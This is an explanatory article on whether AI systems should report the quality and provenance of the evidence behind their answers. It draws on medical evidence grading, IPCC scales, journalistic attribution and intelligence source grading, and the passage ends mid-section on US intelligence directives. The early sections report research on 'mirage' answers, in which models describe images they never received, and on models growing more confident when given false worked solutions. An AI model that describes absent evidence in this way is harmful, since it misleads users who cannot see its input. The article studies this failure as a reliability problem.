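# Should AI systems report the quality and provenance of the evidence behind their answers?

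## What does it mean for an AI system to report the quality and origin of its evidence?

AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions about photographs, recordings, documents and web pages, and this material is often poor. For example, a user might photograph a pill bottle and ask what the pill is for, but the label in the photo is badly blurred. The system might answer "Ibuprofen, a common pain reliever," or "Probably ibuprofen, I'm about 70% sure." Or it might answer that the label is too blurred to read, that the little it can make out fits ibuprofen, and that a sharper photo would settle the question.

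The same model could give all of these answers from the same photo. A user who gets the bare answer has no reason to doubt it. The 70% gives the user a reason to hesitate but doesn't suggest what to do next. Only the remark about the label prompts the user to take another picture. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public document on how the company wants its models to behave, includes nearly the same case and recommends a reply that says the label is hard to read.

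Such remarks are clearly useful in a case like the pill bottle, but it is less obvious how often AI systems should make them. Most photos are good enough to answer the question, and people would probably learn to skip the warnings if every answer had one.

### The basic terms

Evidence is whatever an answer is based on: an image, a recording, a document, a search result, the output of a software tool, or the model's memory of its training data (the text and images its developers used to build it). Evidence quality is how well a piece of evidence can support the conclusion drawn from it, given its clarity, completeness, relevance and reliability. Quality therefore depends on the conclusion, so a blurred photo of a user's pill bottle can be excellent evidence that the user owns the bottle but bad evidence about what is inside.

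Provenance is where a piece of evidence came from and what happened to it before the model received it. For a photo, this includes who took it, when, and whether anyone cropped or edited it. A disclosure is a statement to the user about the quality or provenance of the evidence behind an answer. It can accompany an answer or replace one. Saying only "I can't help with that" is not a disclosure, because it doesn't tell the user what was wrong with the evidence.

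Confidence is the probability, in numbers or words, that a model gives to its answer being right. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the answers are right. For example, when a well-calibrated model states 70% confidence, it is right about 70% of the time. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) measured both in GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 200 science questions. Given only the question, GPT-4o stated an average confidence of 92.5% and got 73% right. When the researchers added a passage that supported the correct answer, confidence rose to 98.6% and accuracy to 91.5%. The passage reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy from about 20 percentage points to about 7, but the model was still overconfident.

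### Five weaknesses

Evidence can be weak because it has low resolution, meaning that it never held enough detail. If a licence plate covers only a dozen pixels of a street photo, enlarging the photo can't recover letters that the camera didn't record. Evidence can also be degraded, meaning that blur, noise, glare, compression or repeated copying has damaged detail that did exist. On a photocopy of a photocopy of a lab report, a 3 may look like an 8, but the hospital still has the original, so the user can ask for it.

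Legible text can still be weak evidence. If a model answers a question about a drug's side effects from a blog post that summarises a clinical trial, its evidence is secondhand. The answer repeats whatever the blogger got wrong, and a reader who wants to check it needs the trial. Possible manipulation is harder to see. If a buyer sends a seller a screenshot of a bank transfer, an altered amount would look the same as a real one. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers who send images to Claude, warns that Claude cannot determine whether an image is AI-generated.

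The last weakness is missing input. For example, a user might ask a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text as input and answers in text) about a chest X-ray, but the upload fails and the model receives only the question. The model often describes a scan anyway instead of asking for the missing one. Researchers call such an answer a mirage because it describes an image the model was never given, without indicating that the image is missing.

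*MIRAGE* (2026) compared the reasoning that models wrote with and without an image and found no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions. Some answers were correct even though the reasoning cited visual features that did not exist. The models probably relied on their priors, meaning what they expect before they look at the evidence. Test questions tend to follow patterns, and many have leaked into training data. Mentioning the name of the test was enough to raise the models' accuracy significantly. A correct answer about an image is therefore weak evidence that the model used the image.

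### Why a confidence figure is not enough

Suppose the user gives up on the label, takes out a pill and photographs its imprint, the letters and numbers the manufacturer stamped into it. Here are two versions of what could happen next, with invented figures.

In case 1, the photo is sharp and the imprint is easy to read, but two different pills, A and B, share that imprint. Pill A sells 70 packets for every 30 of pill B, so the model answers "pill A" with 70% confidence.

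In case 2 the photo is blurred and the imprint is illegible. Here A and B have different imprints and are equally common. The only clue is the blurred outline, which favors A over B by 7 to 3. The model again answers "pill A" with 70% confidence.

The arithmetic follows Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. The odds of A against B after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by how many times as probable the evidence is if A is true than if B is. Case 1 gives 7/3 × 1 and case 2 gives 1 × 7/3. Both equal odds of 7 to 3, or a 70% probability of A.

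| | Case 1: sharp photo, shared imprint | Case 2: blurred photo, different imprints |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of A against B before the photo | 7 to 3 | 1 to 1 |
| How far the photo favours A | 1 to 1 | 7 to 3 |
| Confidence in A | 70% | 70% |
| Wrong answers per 100 users, if the model answers at once | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong answers per 100 users, after a sharper photo | 30 | 0 |

A sharper photo would resolve case 2 by making the imprint legible. In case 1, it would show the same shared imprint, so the user would do better to look for the prescription. The user cannot tell from the confidence figure which case applies. Better calibration would not help, because a model that assigns 70% confidence in both cases and is right 70% of the time is already perfectly calibrated.

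Disclosure is useful when the user can still get better evidence, or knows something about the evidence that the model does not. The person holding the pill, for example, can get better evidence in a few seconds. If the user had to act immediately and could learn nothing more, only the 70% would matter, and a rational person would treat the two cases alike.

Provenance also matters when people combine answers. Suppose the user in case 2 sends the blurred photo to a second AI system, which also replies "pill A, 70%". If the second system had worked from a separate photo with its own, unrelated blur, the two answers would be independent evidence and their odds would multiply: 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, or a probability of about 84%. But both replies rest on the same photo, so the second adds almost nothing and the user should stay near 70%. Users can't tell from confidence figures alone whether two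 answers rest on independent evidence.

The economist John Maynard Keynes drew an older version of this distinction in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). He held that the probability of a claim depends on the balance of evidence for and against it, while the weight of the argument depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. New relevant evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. A second sharp photo adds no weight in case 1, because it is irrelevant to the choice between A and B, but it adds a good deal in case 2. Keynes doubted that the idea had much practical significance. He also thought that people often cannot rank two bodies of evidence by weight, which suggests that it will usually be easier for an AI system to state what evidence is missing than to give a second number beside the confidence figure.

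### How evidence reaches a model, and what it loses on the way

A model never handles the pill bottle, and it may not receive the photo that the user took. The software between the user and the model loses some of the evidence.

Images are often shrunk before an AI model processes them. For older Claude models, Anthropic reduces a photo of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels to 1,456 by 819, about a seventh of the original pixels. Letters that were 20 pixels tall end up less than 8 pixels tall. For Claude 4.7 and later models, the same photo is reduced only to 2,576 by 1,449. Anthropic warns that resizing can make text less legible, and developers can choose to have an oversized image produce an error instead. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra receives this photo at full size by default, but the "low" detail setting shrinks it to fit within 512 by 512 pixels, which leaves the same letters under 3 pixels tall. The app's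 developer picks the setting, and the user usually doesn't know it exists.

When the user sees a sharp photo but the model receives a blurry, resized copy, a complaint that "the label is unreadable" seems absurd to the user, who can read it. An accurate disclosure would describe the copy that reached the model. But the model can't compare that copy with the original, so it may have no way to detect the resizing unless the surrounding software passes on a note about it.

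Provenance also gets lost. A phone typically stores the time of a photo, and perhaps the place, in the file's metadata. Claude receives no image metadata, and OpenAI's models don't process metadata or the original file name. When a user asks whether a picture dates from last Tuesday, the only record that bears directly on the question may not have reached the model.

Recordings are treated similarly. By default, Google passes its Gemini models one frame per second of video, so a collision that lasts half a second can fall between two frames. Some newer Gemini models also have a mode that lets them request more frames as needed. According to Google's *Audio understanding*, another guide for developers, Google reduces sound to 16 kilobits per second and merges all channels into one. A phone call recorded with each speaker on a separate channel would therefore reach the model with both voices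 mixed together.

Information about evidence can also be lost in search results, tools and training data. A search tool may return extracts from a page without the sentence that names the original source. A database can return an empty result because the file does not exist or because the model lacks permission to open it, and the model can't tell which unless the tool adds an error message. In long ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI cuts older messages to make room for newer ones, and users may not know which parts the model can still see. The loss is most extreme in training, which leaves adjusted numbers inside the model and usually no record of which text a given fact came from. A model that answers from memory may therefore have no provenance to report except that it is answering from memory.

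### Noticing, using and reporting a weakness

When the evidence is in poor condition and the answer contains no warning, one of three things has gone wrong. The model may have failed to detect the weakness. Detecting it means that the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, differ between a sharp label and a blurred one in a way that tracks the blur, which doesn't require anything like human awareness. The model may have detected the weakness but not used it, giving the same answer with the same confidence as it would for a sharp label. Or the weakness may have changed the answer without the model telling the user.

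A model can adjust its answer to the quality of its evidence without reporting that quality, or report it without adjusting the answer. Given a blurry photo of a medicine, it might answer "a common painkiller" instead of "ibuprofen" because of the blur, but never mention the blur. It might also mention the blur and still recommend a dose with 95% confidence. A model that adds a stock line about image quality to every answer, even when the photo is sharp, is reporting quality without noticing it.

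Use of evidence is the easiest to test from outside. Researchers ask the same question with deliberately altered evidence, called a counterfactual input, such as a blurred or blank image in place of a clear one, and check whether the answer changes. Kim and colleagues did this with text, giving the older GPT-3.5 Turbo school maths problems first alone and then with a worked solution whose statements they had replaced with conflicting ones. Alone, the model got 7.8% right and stated an average confidence of 74%. With the false solution, it got 2.3% right and its confidence rose to 93%. GPT-4o did somewhat better on the same test. Its confidence fell from 92% to 88%, but its accuracy also fell, from 24% to 16.5%.

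Results like these cannot show whether a model missed the weakness or registered it and answered anyway. *Mirage Probes* (2026) approaches this problem for images by running each question with and without its image, then comparing the two responses to label the with-image response as mirage-like or not. This comparison is needed because a mirage cannot be observed directly in the output when an image is present. The paper then tests whether the label can be read from the model's internal activations. If it can, the model carries information about its own reliance on the image that is missing from its answers. The label is still only a proxy, because two similar responses suggest, but do not prove, that the image made little difference.

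Of these abilities, only reporting reaches the people who depend on the answer. A radiology report, a figure extracted from an invoice or an action by an AI agent may go to a person or program that never saw the model's input. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) argues that checks for missing evidence take little effort only when the output signals the gap, and that a model which reports evidence it never received "fails silently". Separate detectors can look for such failures while the model is running, but they add overhead to every use and leave the model just as likely to invent evidence again.

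## How do science and medicine state how good their evidence is?

Doctors who follow a treatment guideline have rarely read all the trials behind it, and patients usually can't judge whether their scan came out clearly. Medicine and climate science have formal systems for telling such people how good the evidence is. Some grade a whole body of research, while others describe a single specimen or image. The second kind is closest to an AI system reporting that a photo is blurred.

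### GRADE: rating a body of research

The most widely used system for rating medical research is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). It is used mainly by systematic reviewers, who collect every study they can find on a question, often pool the results into one estimate, and then rate the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* defines "high" as meaning that the reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate, and "moderate" as meaning that it is probably close but could be substantially different.

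The starting level depends on the type of study. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025), part of a simplified guide to the system, starts randomised trials at high and observational studies at low. A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments by chance, so the groups should differ only in their treatment. In an observational study, patients and doctors choose the treatment, and the patients who get it may be healthier to begin with. Statistical adjustment often removes only part of that difference.

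Reviewers then look for five problems:

| Reason to lower the rating | What reviewers look for |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in design or conduct, such as patients who know which treatment they are getting |
| Inconsistency | Studies that disagree about the effect |
| Indirectness | Patients, treatments or outcomes that differ from those in the question |
| Imprecision | A margin of error so wide that it includes both an important benefit and an important harm |
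| Publication bias | Signs that studies with disappointing results never appeared |

A serious problem lowers a randomised trial's rating by one level, and a very serious one by two, according to *Potential benefits of music-based therapies on rehabilitation outcomes*, a review that used the system.

Publication bias is the hardest of the five to detect because it involves results that were never published or were misreported. Guyatt and colleagues describe 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. Someone searching the journals would therefore have found 51 trials, 48 of them apparently favourable. Reviewers seldom have the regulator's files, so they describe publication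 bias as either "undetected" or "strongly suspected" and have no term for ruling it out.

One of the reviews that Guyatt and colleagues discuss examined whether adding the antibiotic azithromycin to a deep cleaning helps patients with chronic gum disease. It measured the share of places on the gums that bled under a dentist's probe. The evidence came from four randomised trials, so its rating started at high. Only one trial, with 28 patients, had a low risk of bias. In that trial, bleeding was 5.4 percentage points higher with the antibiotic, but the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data) ran from 9.0 points lower to 19.8 points higher.

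That result was too imprecise to support a conclusion, so the reviewers pooled all four trials. The pooled estimate was a 6.7-point reduction in bleeding, with an interval from 2.9 to 10.4. However, the three trials with a high risk of bias supplied 85% of the weight in this estimate, so the reviewers lowered their rating of the evidence. This takes the rating from high to moderate if they find no other problems.

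Weak studies don't always lower the rating of the evidence. In a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the drugs shortened hospital stays by 4.4 days in six trials with a high risk of bias (359 patients in total), but by only 1.0 day in three trials with a low risk (1,288 patients). The reviewers used the 1.0-day estimate instead of lowering the rating.

Reviewers can also raise a rating, mainly when observational studies find a large effect, because hidden differences between the groups are unlikely to be large enough to explain it. An effect that more than doubles a risk can justify raising the rating by one level, and a more than fivefold effect can justify two. One review found that the odds of sudden infant death were about 4.5 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs, which would raise the rating of this evidence from low to moderate.

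A dose-response pattern, in which the effect increases with exposure, can also raise the rating of evidence, but it can mislead. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee. Those people also smoked more, and smoking was the cause.

The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* requires reviewers to consider explicitly every reason to change a rating, and to rate each important outcome separately. The evidence that a drug lowers blood pressure could be high-certainty while the evidence that it prevents strokes is low-certainty. Reviewers publish the ratings in a table beside the estimated effects. HIFA's *Final papers on GRADE* (2025) explains that the table also gives the reasons for each change. *Indocyanine green (ICG) guided thyroidectomy versus conventional thyroidectomy*, a review of a surgical technique, rates eight outcomes and gives the starting level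 and every later change in footnotes.

Some critics object that randomised trials start with a higher rating than other studies. GRADE's rules for raising a rating partly address this objection, and Guyatt and colleagues also make an exception for harms that only the treatment can cause. Their example is a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, which found bleeding in 1.64 per 1,000 and a perforated bowel in 0.85 per 1,000. People who have not had the procedure almost never suffer these injuries in a given month, so the study gives high-certainty evidence without a comparison group.

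### The IPCC's two scales

A GRADE rating describes how far to trust an estimate. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, also has to tell governments how probable various outcomes are. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) provides one scale for how far to trust a finding and another for how probable an outcome is.

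The IPCC's first scale is called confidence. Authors judge whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also judge whether agreement is low, medium or high. From these two judgements they choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report the two judgements without a confidence level. The guidance note warns readers not to interpret the levels as probabilities, so they differ from the confidence figure an AI model gives.

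The second scale, likelihood, does express probability. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. "About as likely as not" means 33% to 66%. It would suit a fair coin toss, but authors may not use it to express a lack of knowledge, such as when nobody has studied a question.

Most findings carry only one of the two ratings. Authors who give a likelihood may leave out the confidence level if it is high or very high, so a reader who doesn't know this rule would miss that "likely" on its own is meant to imply good evidence. Authors must also write a "traceable account" of how they judged the evidence and agreement behind each key finding, so readers can look up the reasons. When the evidence is overwhelming, authors may state a finding as fact.

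The IPCC adopted this common guidance after its authors used the scales inconsistently. According to its *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017), one working group on the previous assessment mostly used likelihood, another combined confidence with likelihood, and a third rated only the amount of evidence and the level of agreement. Readers could not easily compare findings across the three volumes.

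### Statements about a specimen or an image

Laboratories that examine cervical smears for signs of cancer also report whether the specimen was good enough to evaluate. Most in the United States use a format called the Bethesda System. Lin and Peevey (2016), in *Cytopathology*, describe its 2014 version, in which each report labels the specimen "satisfactory" or "unsatisfactory for evaluation". An unsatisfactory report also states whether the laboratory rejected the specimen or examined it, and the standard wording has a blank for the reason, such as a broken slide or obscuring blood.

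Laboratories judge whether a cervical sample is adequate partly by the number of cells in it. A conventional smear needs roughly 8,000 to 12,000 well-preserved, clearly visible cells of the relevant type, and a liquid-based sample needs about 5,000. Laboratories can accept fewer in some patients, for example after chemotherapy.

Earlier versions of the Bethesda System had a middle category for smears, "satisfactory but limited by". Eurocytology's *Specimen Adequacy* says the phrase confused many clinicians. The current version omits the category but keeps the information, so a report can list a smear as satisfactory and note that blood partly obscured it.

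Any cervical smear with abnormal cells counts as satisfactory, however poor it is otherwise, because a smear with too few cells to show that the cervix is healthy can still show that something is wrong. Doctors apply the same reasoning to tests for human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus behind most cervical cancers. If the smear is unsatisfactory, they disregard a negative HPV result from the same visit but follow up a positive one.

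The ASCCP, the American society that publishes guidelines on cervical screening, recommends repeating an unsatisfactory smear as soon as convenient and within four months. If the second smear is also unsatisfactory, it recommends that the doctor examine the cervix directly with a magnifying instrument. The older guidance was to wait at least two months before repeating the test, but the society dropped this because the delay could harm patients who had cancer. Lin and Peevey cite a study in which patients with unsatisfactory smears later had significantly more cancer and precancerous changes than patients with satisfactory ones. Treating unreadable smears as normal would therefore miss patients at higher risk.

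Radiologists make similar statements about images. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* advises them to report anything that may have made the examination less accurate or prevented an answer to the doctor's question, and to suggest further tests where appropriate. The college says radiologists may depart from this guidance with good reason. The Canadian Association of Radiologists' *Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2025) says that an ideal report gives either an opinion or an explanation of the limitations, with suggestions for other tests when necessary.

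Liver cancer screening has a more exact system. People with cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver, have a high risk of liver cancer, so guidelines recommend an ultrasound scan every six months. The radiologist rates each scan twice, once for whether there is a suspicious finding and once, with a visualization score, for how well the scan showed the liver. *Patient centered HCC surveillance* (Heald, Fetzer and colleagues, 2024) defines the score's three levels. At VIS-A, nearly the whole liver is visible. At VIS-B, the scan may miss lesions smaller than 10 mm. At VIS-C, severe limitations may hide large parts of the liver.

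The score matters most when the scan looks normal. *Optimizing US for HCC surveillance* (Rodgers, Fetzer and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which ultrasound detected more than 75% of cancers at VIS-A or VIS-B but only 27% at VIS-C. Suppose that 3% of patients have a tumour and that 10% of healthy livers produce a false alarm (both figures are invented). If the scan detects 75% of tumours, a normal result lowers a patient's chance of having one from 3% to about 0.9%. If it detects 27%, the chance falls only to about 2.4%. Without the score, both patients would receive the same report that no tumour was seen.

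After a VIS-C scan, the guidelines suggest another ultrasound within three months, because more than half of repeat scans are clearer. If the second scan is also VIS-C, doctors should consider another method, such as MRI. Patients with a known cause of poor images, such as severe obesity, can switch methods after the first scan.

Rodgers and colleagues show why a repeat scan can help. A 60-year-old man in hospital with liver disease could not change position or hold his breath during his scan, and the images showed nothing suspicious. A few months later, as an outpatient, he had a clearer scan that showed a 2.3 cm nodule, and an MRI identified it as liver cancer.

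### How far experts agree

These ratings are only useful if experts who look at the same evidence give similar ones. *Ultrasound Liver Imaging Reporting and Data System (US LI-RADS) Visualization Score* (Tiyarattanachai, Bird and colleagues, 2021) reports how closely nine radiologists agreed when they independently scored the same 90 liver scans. The intraclass correlation was 0.70, which the authors call good agreement. This figure is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the scans rather than between the readers. Agreement was no closer among senior radiologists (0.68) than among fellows (0.76), and the margins of error overlapped.

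Agreement fell to 0.58 for patients with cirrhosis, the main group that needs screening. The researchers picked 30 scans from each level, although only 1.9% of the scans in their records were VIS-C. Mixing good and bad scans evenly tends to raise the agreement statistic, so it would probably be lower in everyday work.

Even so, experts are also inconsistent in the readings that such scores qualify. *False Negative Results in Cervical Cancer Screening* cites a study of almost 5,000 slides in which agreement on mild abnormalities had a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two statistics aren't directly comparable, but they don't suggest that experts judge an image's quality less consistently than its content. A chapter of the Bethesda System's atlas, also called *Specimen Adequacy*, reports that laboratories applied some of the early adequacy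 criteria inconsistently. The 2001 revision therefore based its criteria on published data where possible.

GRADE leaves more to judgement. Studies have found low agreement between reviewers who use RoB 2, a leading tool for judging risk of bias in trials. Guyatt and colleagues also compare three reviews that could rate the same study differently, because one classed a study as high-risk if it had a single serious flaw, another required two and the third required three. They consider one or two flaws a reasonable threshold, but doubt that anyone can prove which is right, because nobody knows how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias. They ask reviewers to state their threshold and explain it.

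The tools are also hard to use, and reviewers often misapply one of the main ones for observational studies. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, Hultcrantz and colleagues, 2025) presents its simplified guide as a response to users' need for a concise one.

The IPCC's guidance allows different confidence levels for the same evidence and agreement. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each author write down a judgement before the discussion starts.

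### What could carry over to AI

The most useful feature to copy is a fixed vocabulary with measured error rates. A doctor learns more from "VIS-C" than from "poor image quality", because researchers have counted how many tumours such scans miss. An AI developer could have a model sort thousands of test photos into three quality levels, count its wrong answers at each level and publish the results. Without those counts, a user can't tell whether "limited" means 5 or 50 errors in 100. Developers would also need to test whether the model assigns the levels correctly and whether users pay attention to them. The confusion over "satisfactory but limited by" suggests that each label should make clear whether the evidence was usable.

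The model should also give a reason whenever it lowers a rating, because different problems need different fixes. A user can tilt a pill bottle to remove glare, or move closer and photograph only the label if the app shrank the photo. A stated reason also lets others check the rating. Anyone who doubts the azithromycin rating can look for the flaws in the three trials. A model's reason is harder to check, because the model may name a flaw that had no effect on its answer.

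Judging the quality of the evidence separately from the conclusion helps a model decide when a warning matters. Suppose a user sends a dim photo of a used car and asks whether the car has rust. If rust is visible around a wheel, the poor light hardly matters. If none is visible, the user needs to know that the photo was too dark to rule it out.

A disclosure should include a next step and a fallback. A model that can't read a pill's imprint could ask for a sharper photo and, if that is also illegible, suggest taking the pill to a pharmacist. Laboratories can insist on a repeat sample partly because they seldom need one, since only about 2% of cervical samples are unsatisfactory. If a model asked for a new photo in every third conversation, many users would probably stop sending photos.

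## How do journalists and intelligence analysts state where their information came from?

Unlike reviewers of medical trials, who can name every study and let readers look it up, reporters and intelligence analysts often can't name their sources, because those people would lose their jobs or even their lives if identified. Both professions therefore have rules for describing a source without identifying it, and for telling readers which claims somebody has checked.

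### How newsrooms attribute what they publish

The Associated Press (AP), a news agency that supplies stories to outlets worldwide, requires its reporters to attribute any disputable fact that they did not witness, gather or confirm themselves. According to AP's *When is it OK to use anonymous sources?*, the attribution belongs in the same sentence as the fact. For example, a reporter who sees a building on fire can describe the flames without crediting anyone, but if a fire chief tells the reporter that faulty wiring started the fire, the story has to credit the chief.

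Journalists must also attribute facts they take from other news organisations. Poynter's *AP issues new crediting and attribution guidelines* quotes AP's rule, which covers newspapers, websites, broadcasters and blogs, whether or not they are AP members. The credit is partly a courtesy to the other outlet, but it also shows readers that AP is passing on a claim its own reporters have not confirmed.

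AP allows anonymous sources only for information, not for opinion or speculation. The information must be vital to the story and available only on condition of anonymity, and the source must be reliable and in a position to know. A manager must approve the material, and AP routinely asks for more than one independent source. News Literacy Matters, a site hosted by the City University of New York, points out that the reporter and the manager know who the source is. The source is anonymous only to the reader, who has to rely on the story's description.

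The Associated Press wants reporters to describe an unnamed source as specifically as possible, for example as "a senior official in the agency directly involved in the discussions", which at least explains how the person knows. Reporters should also give the source's motive when it is relevant and say, as far as they can, how they obtained a leaked document. AP bans quotes from social media accounts whose real owner is unknown. It also bans citing unnamed "diplomats" or "analysts" for views that a reporter could easily get from someone willing to be named.

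Editors at about one in four newspapers that responded to a survey said they never let reporters quote anonymous sources, according to the Associated Press' *Many newspapers never permit use of anonymous sources* (2005). One editor said his paper's rules would have excluded Deep Throat, the FBI official who helped *The Washington Post* uncover the Watergate scandal.

A named source can also mislead. The International Fact-Checking Network, an association of fact-checking organisations, requires its members to disclose a source's interests if a reader might reasonably conclude that those interests could affect the accuracy of the evidence (quoted in Schlichtkrull, 2024, *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*). For example, if a soft drink company paid for a study on sugar and obesity, a fact-checker who cites the study would have to mention the funding.

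### How newsrooms check a picture from the public

Suppose someone posts a video of a flooded street and says it shows this morning's storm. Journalists usually begin by searching for earlier copies, because putting a new caption on an old video is one of the easiest ways to fake news. If they find none, they contact the person who seems to have posted it first, ask who filmed it, and request the original file. Social networks often remove the time and place that a phone records, but the original may still contain them.

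They then try to confirm the location by comparing shop signs, road markings and rooflines with satellite and street-level photos. Weather records and the length of the shadows can narrow down the time. Cuts in the sound, or shadows that point in different directions, may reveal editing. Some cameras and editing programs attach a record of a file's origin, which helps if uploading the file doesn't remove it.

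Each of these checks supports a different claim. A matching roofline shows where a video of a flooded street was filmed but not when, because last year's flood may have looked the same. News agencies such as Reuters often state in their captions which of these details they confirmed. For example, a caption may say that the agency confirmed the location from buildings that match satellite images but could not confirm the date.

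The stock phrase "could not be independently verified" is much less informative. In May 2012, the BBC illustrated an online report on a massacre in Houla, Syria, with a photo of a child jumping over rows of wrapped bodies. It warned in the caption that it could not independently verify the image. The photographer Marco di Lauro had taken it in Iraq in 2003. The warning was true, but readers could not tell from it whether anyone had looked for an earlier copy.

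The phrase is easier to defend when a government keeps reporters out of a war zone and they can check little. Even then, they can say what prevented the check in only a few more words. An AI system that replies "I can't verify this photo" could also give the reason. "I can't search for earlier copies of this photo" is more useful, because the user may be able to run that search.

### The Admiralty code

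Intelligence services often receive reports that nobody can check in time, so they grade them instead. The best-known system is the Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War and NATO still uses. The UK Ministry of Defence sets it out in its intelligence doctrine, *JDP 2-00 (4th Edition)* (2023). Each report gets a letter for the source and a number for the information:

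| Grade | The source is | The information is |
|---|---|---|
| A or 1 | completely reliable | confirmed by other sources |
| B or 2 | usually reliable | probably true |
| C or 3 | fairly reliable | possibly true |
| D or 4 | not usually reliable | doubtful |
| E or 5 | unreliable | improbable |
| F or 6 | impossible to judge | impossible to judge |

The letter depends largely on how often the source's earlier reports proved right. Graders also consider the source's motives, expertise and access. The number depends mainly on whether other sources support this particular report.

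Suppose an army wants to know whether a bridge is still standing. A railway clerk whose reports are usually right says that it collapsed at noon, but a drone photo taken at 3 p.m. shows lorries crossing it. The clerk's report is graded B5, with the B for the clerk's record and the 5 for the conflict with the photo. Then a smuggler who has often lied says that the bridge is open. This report is graded E1, because the smuggler is unreliable but the photo supports the claim.

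If the army averaged the letter and the number, both reports would score near the middle of the scale, and an officer could not tell which to believe. Separate grades show the officer that the smuggler is probably right this time, and give him reason to ask why a good source got it wrong. The doctrine mentions two possible reasons, an honest mistake and enemy control of the source.

Graders should revise their grades as new information arrives. If the drone turns out to have photographed a different bridge, the clerk's report is no longer improbable and the smuggler's is no longer confirmed. Their letters can stay the same, because neither person's record has changed.

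A grade of F6 means that the grader has no basis for judging either the source or the information, not that the report is worthless. This distinction would be useful for AI systems, which often find claims on websites they know nothing about. A user should react differently to "I don't know how accurate this site usually is" than to "this site is often wrong".

British police use a simpler scale for sources but also grade how the source knows the information. The College of Policing's *Completing an intelligence report* grades sources as reliable, untested or not reliable. Information gets an A if the source witnessed it, a B if the source heard it from someone else but separate firsthand intelligence supports it, and a C if it is hearsay without such support. D means that officers cannot assess it, and E means that they suspect it is false. An AI system could probably tell A from C more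 easily than it could judge a source's reliability, because an article often makes clear whether its author saw an event or read about it.

Secrecy also limits what readers of a police report can learn about its source. The text of a report must not indicate whether the source is a person or a device, or how close the source was to the events. Officers record their reasons for grading a source "not reliable" in a risk assessment that stays inside the intelligence unit. Another agency that receives the report therefore gets the grade without the reasons, whereas readers of a GRADE table can find the reasons for its ratings in the footnotes.

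### When five reports are really one

Information deserves the top grade, "confirmed by other sources", only if those sources are independent. *JDP 2-00 (4th Edition)* warns about circular reporting, in which a single report comes back through several channels and looks like confirmation.

Suppose a blog reports that a factory is about to close, and such a post is three times as likely if the factory really is closing as if it isn't. The post then favours the claim by 3 to 1. Four news sites rewrite the post without calling anyone. They would have done so whether the blogger was right or wrong, so the five articles together still favour the claim by only 3 to 1. A reader who treated them as independent would multiply 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 and wrongly conclude that they favour it by 243 to 1.

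The difference is large for a reader who starts out thinking that the factory has a 10% chance of closing, which is odds of 1 to 9:

| What the reader has | Favours the claim by | Probability of closure |
|---|---|---|
| The blog post | 3 to 1 | 25% |
| The blog post and four rewrites | 3 to 1 | 25% |
| The blog post and one independent report | 9 to 1 | 50% |
| Five independent reports | 243 to 1 | 96% |

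Real cases are rarely this simple. An editor who drops stories that look wrong adds a little evidence for a story by running it. Two reporters who each interview the same union official have done separate work but still have only one source. Whether reports corroborate each other depends on whether their errors could have a common cause.

Secrecy makes circular reporting harder to detect. If two agencies hide their informants' identities from each other, neither may notice that they are both talking to the same person. The College of Policing tells officers to make sure that corroborating information does not come from the same original source, but officers can only do this if somebody has recorded the source. An AI system that finds the five factory articles online has an easier job, since the rewrites may link to the blog. A later section covers whether current systems follow such links.

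### Curveball

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US government claimed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. Most of the information came from an Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany in 1999. German intelligence questioned him and passed its reports to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which distributed almost 100 of them. The Germans gave American officers almost no access to him.

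An American official who met Curveball in 2000 doubted his reliability, and officers in the CIA's clandestine service later warned colleagues that he might be making things up. But in February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations Security Council about an eyewitness who had supervised one of the laboratories. In 2005 the Silberman-Robb commission, which President George W. Bush had appointed to investigate the failure, concluded that Curveball was a fabricator and that the doubts about him had not reached Powell.

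Powell cited three other sources. He described one as an Iraqi civil engineer who was in a position to know the details, and another only as being in a position to know. The third was an Iraqi major who had defected. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already issued a notice in May 2002 that the major was a fabricator, but it had not withdrawn his original report, so analysts kept using it. A listener who counted four independent witnesses would have given the claim far more weight than it deserved.

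In the Curveball case, intelligence officers did not check the source well enough, and those who noticed problems did not get their warnings to the people relying on him. A grading system could have helped with the second failure, but only if someone had changed the grade and everyone who held the old reports had received the new grade.

### What the US changed

In 2004 Congress created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to oversee the intelligence agencies. In 2007 ODNI issued two directives on how analysts should write, ICD 203 and ICD 206, and has since replaced both with newer versions.

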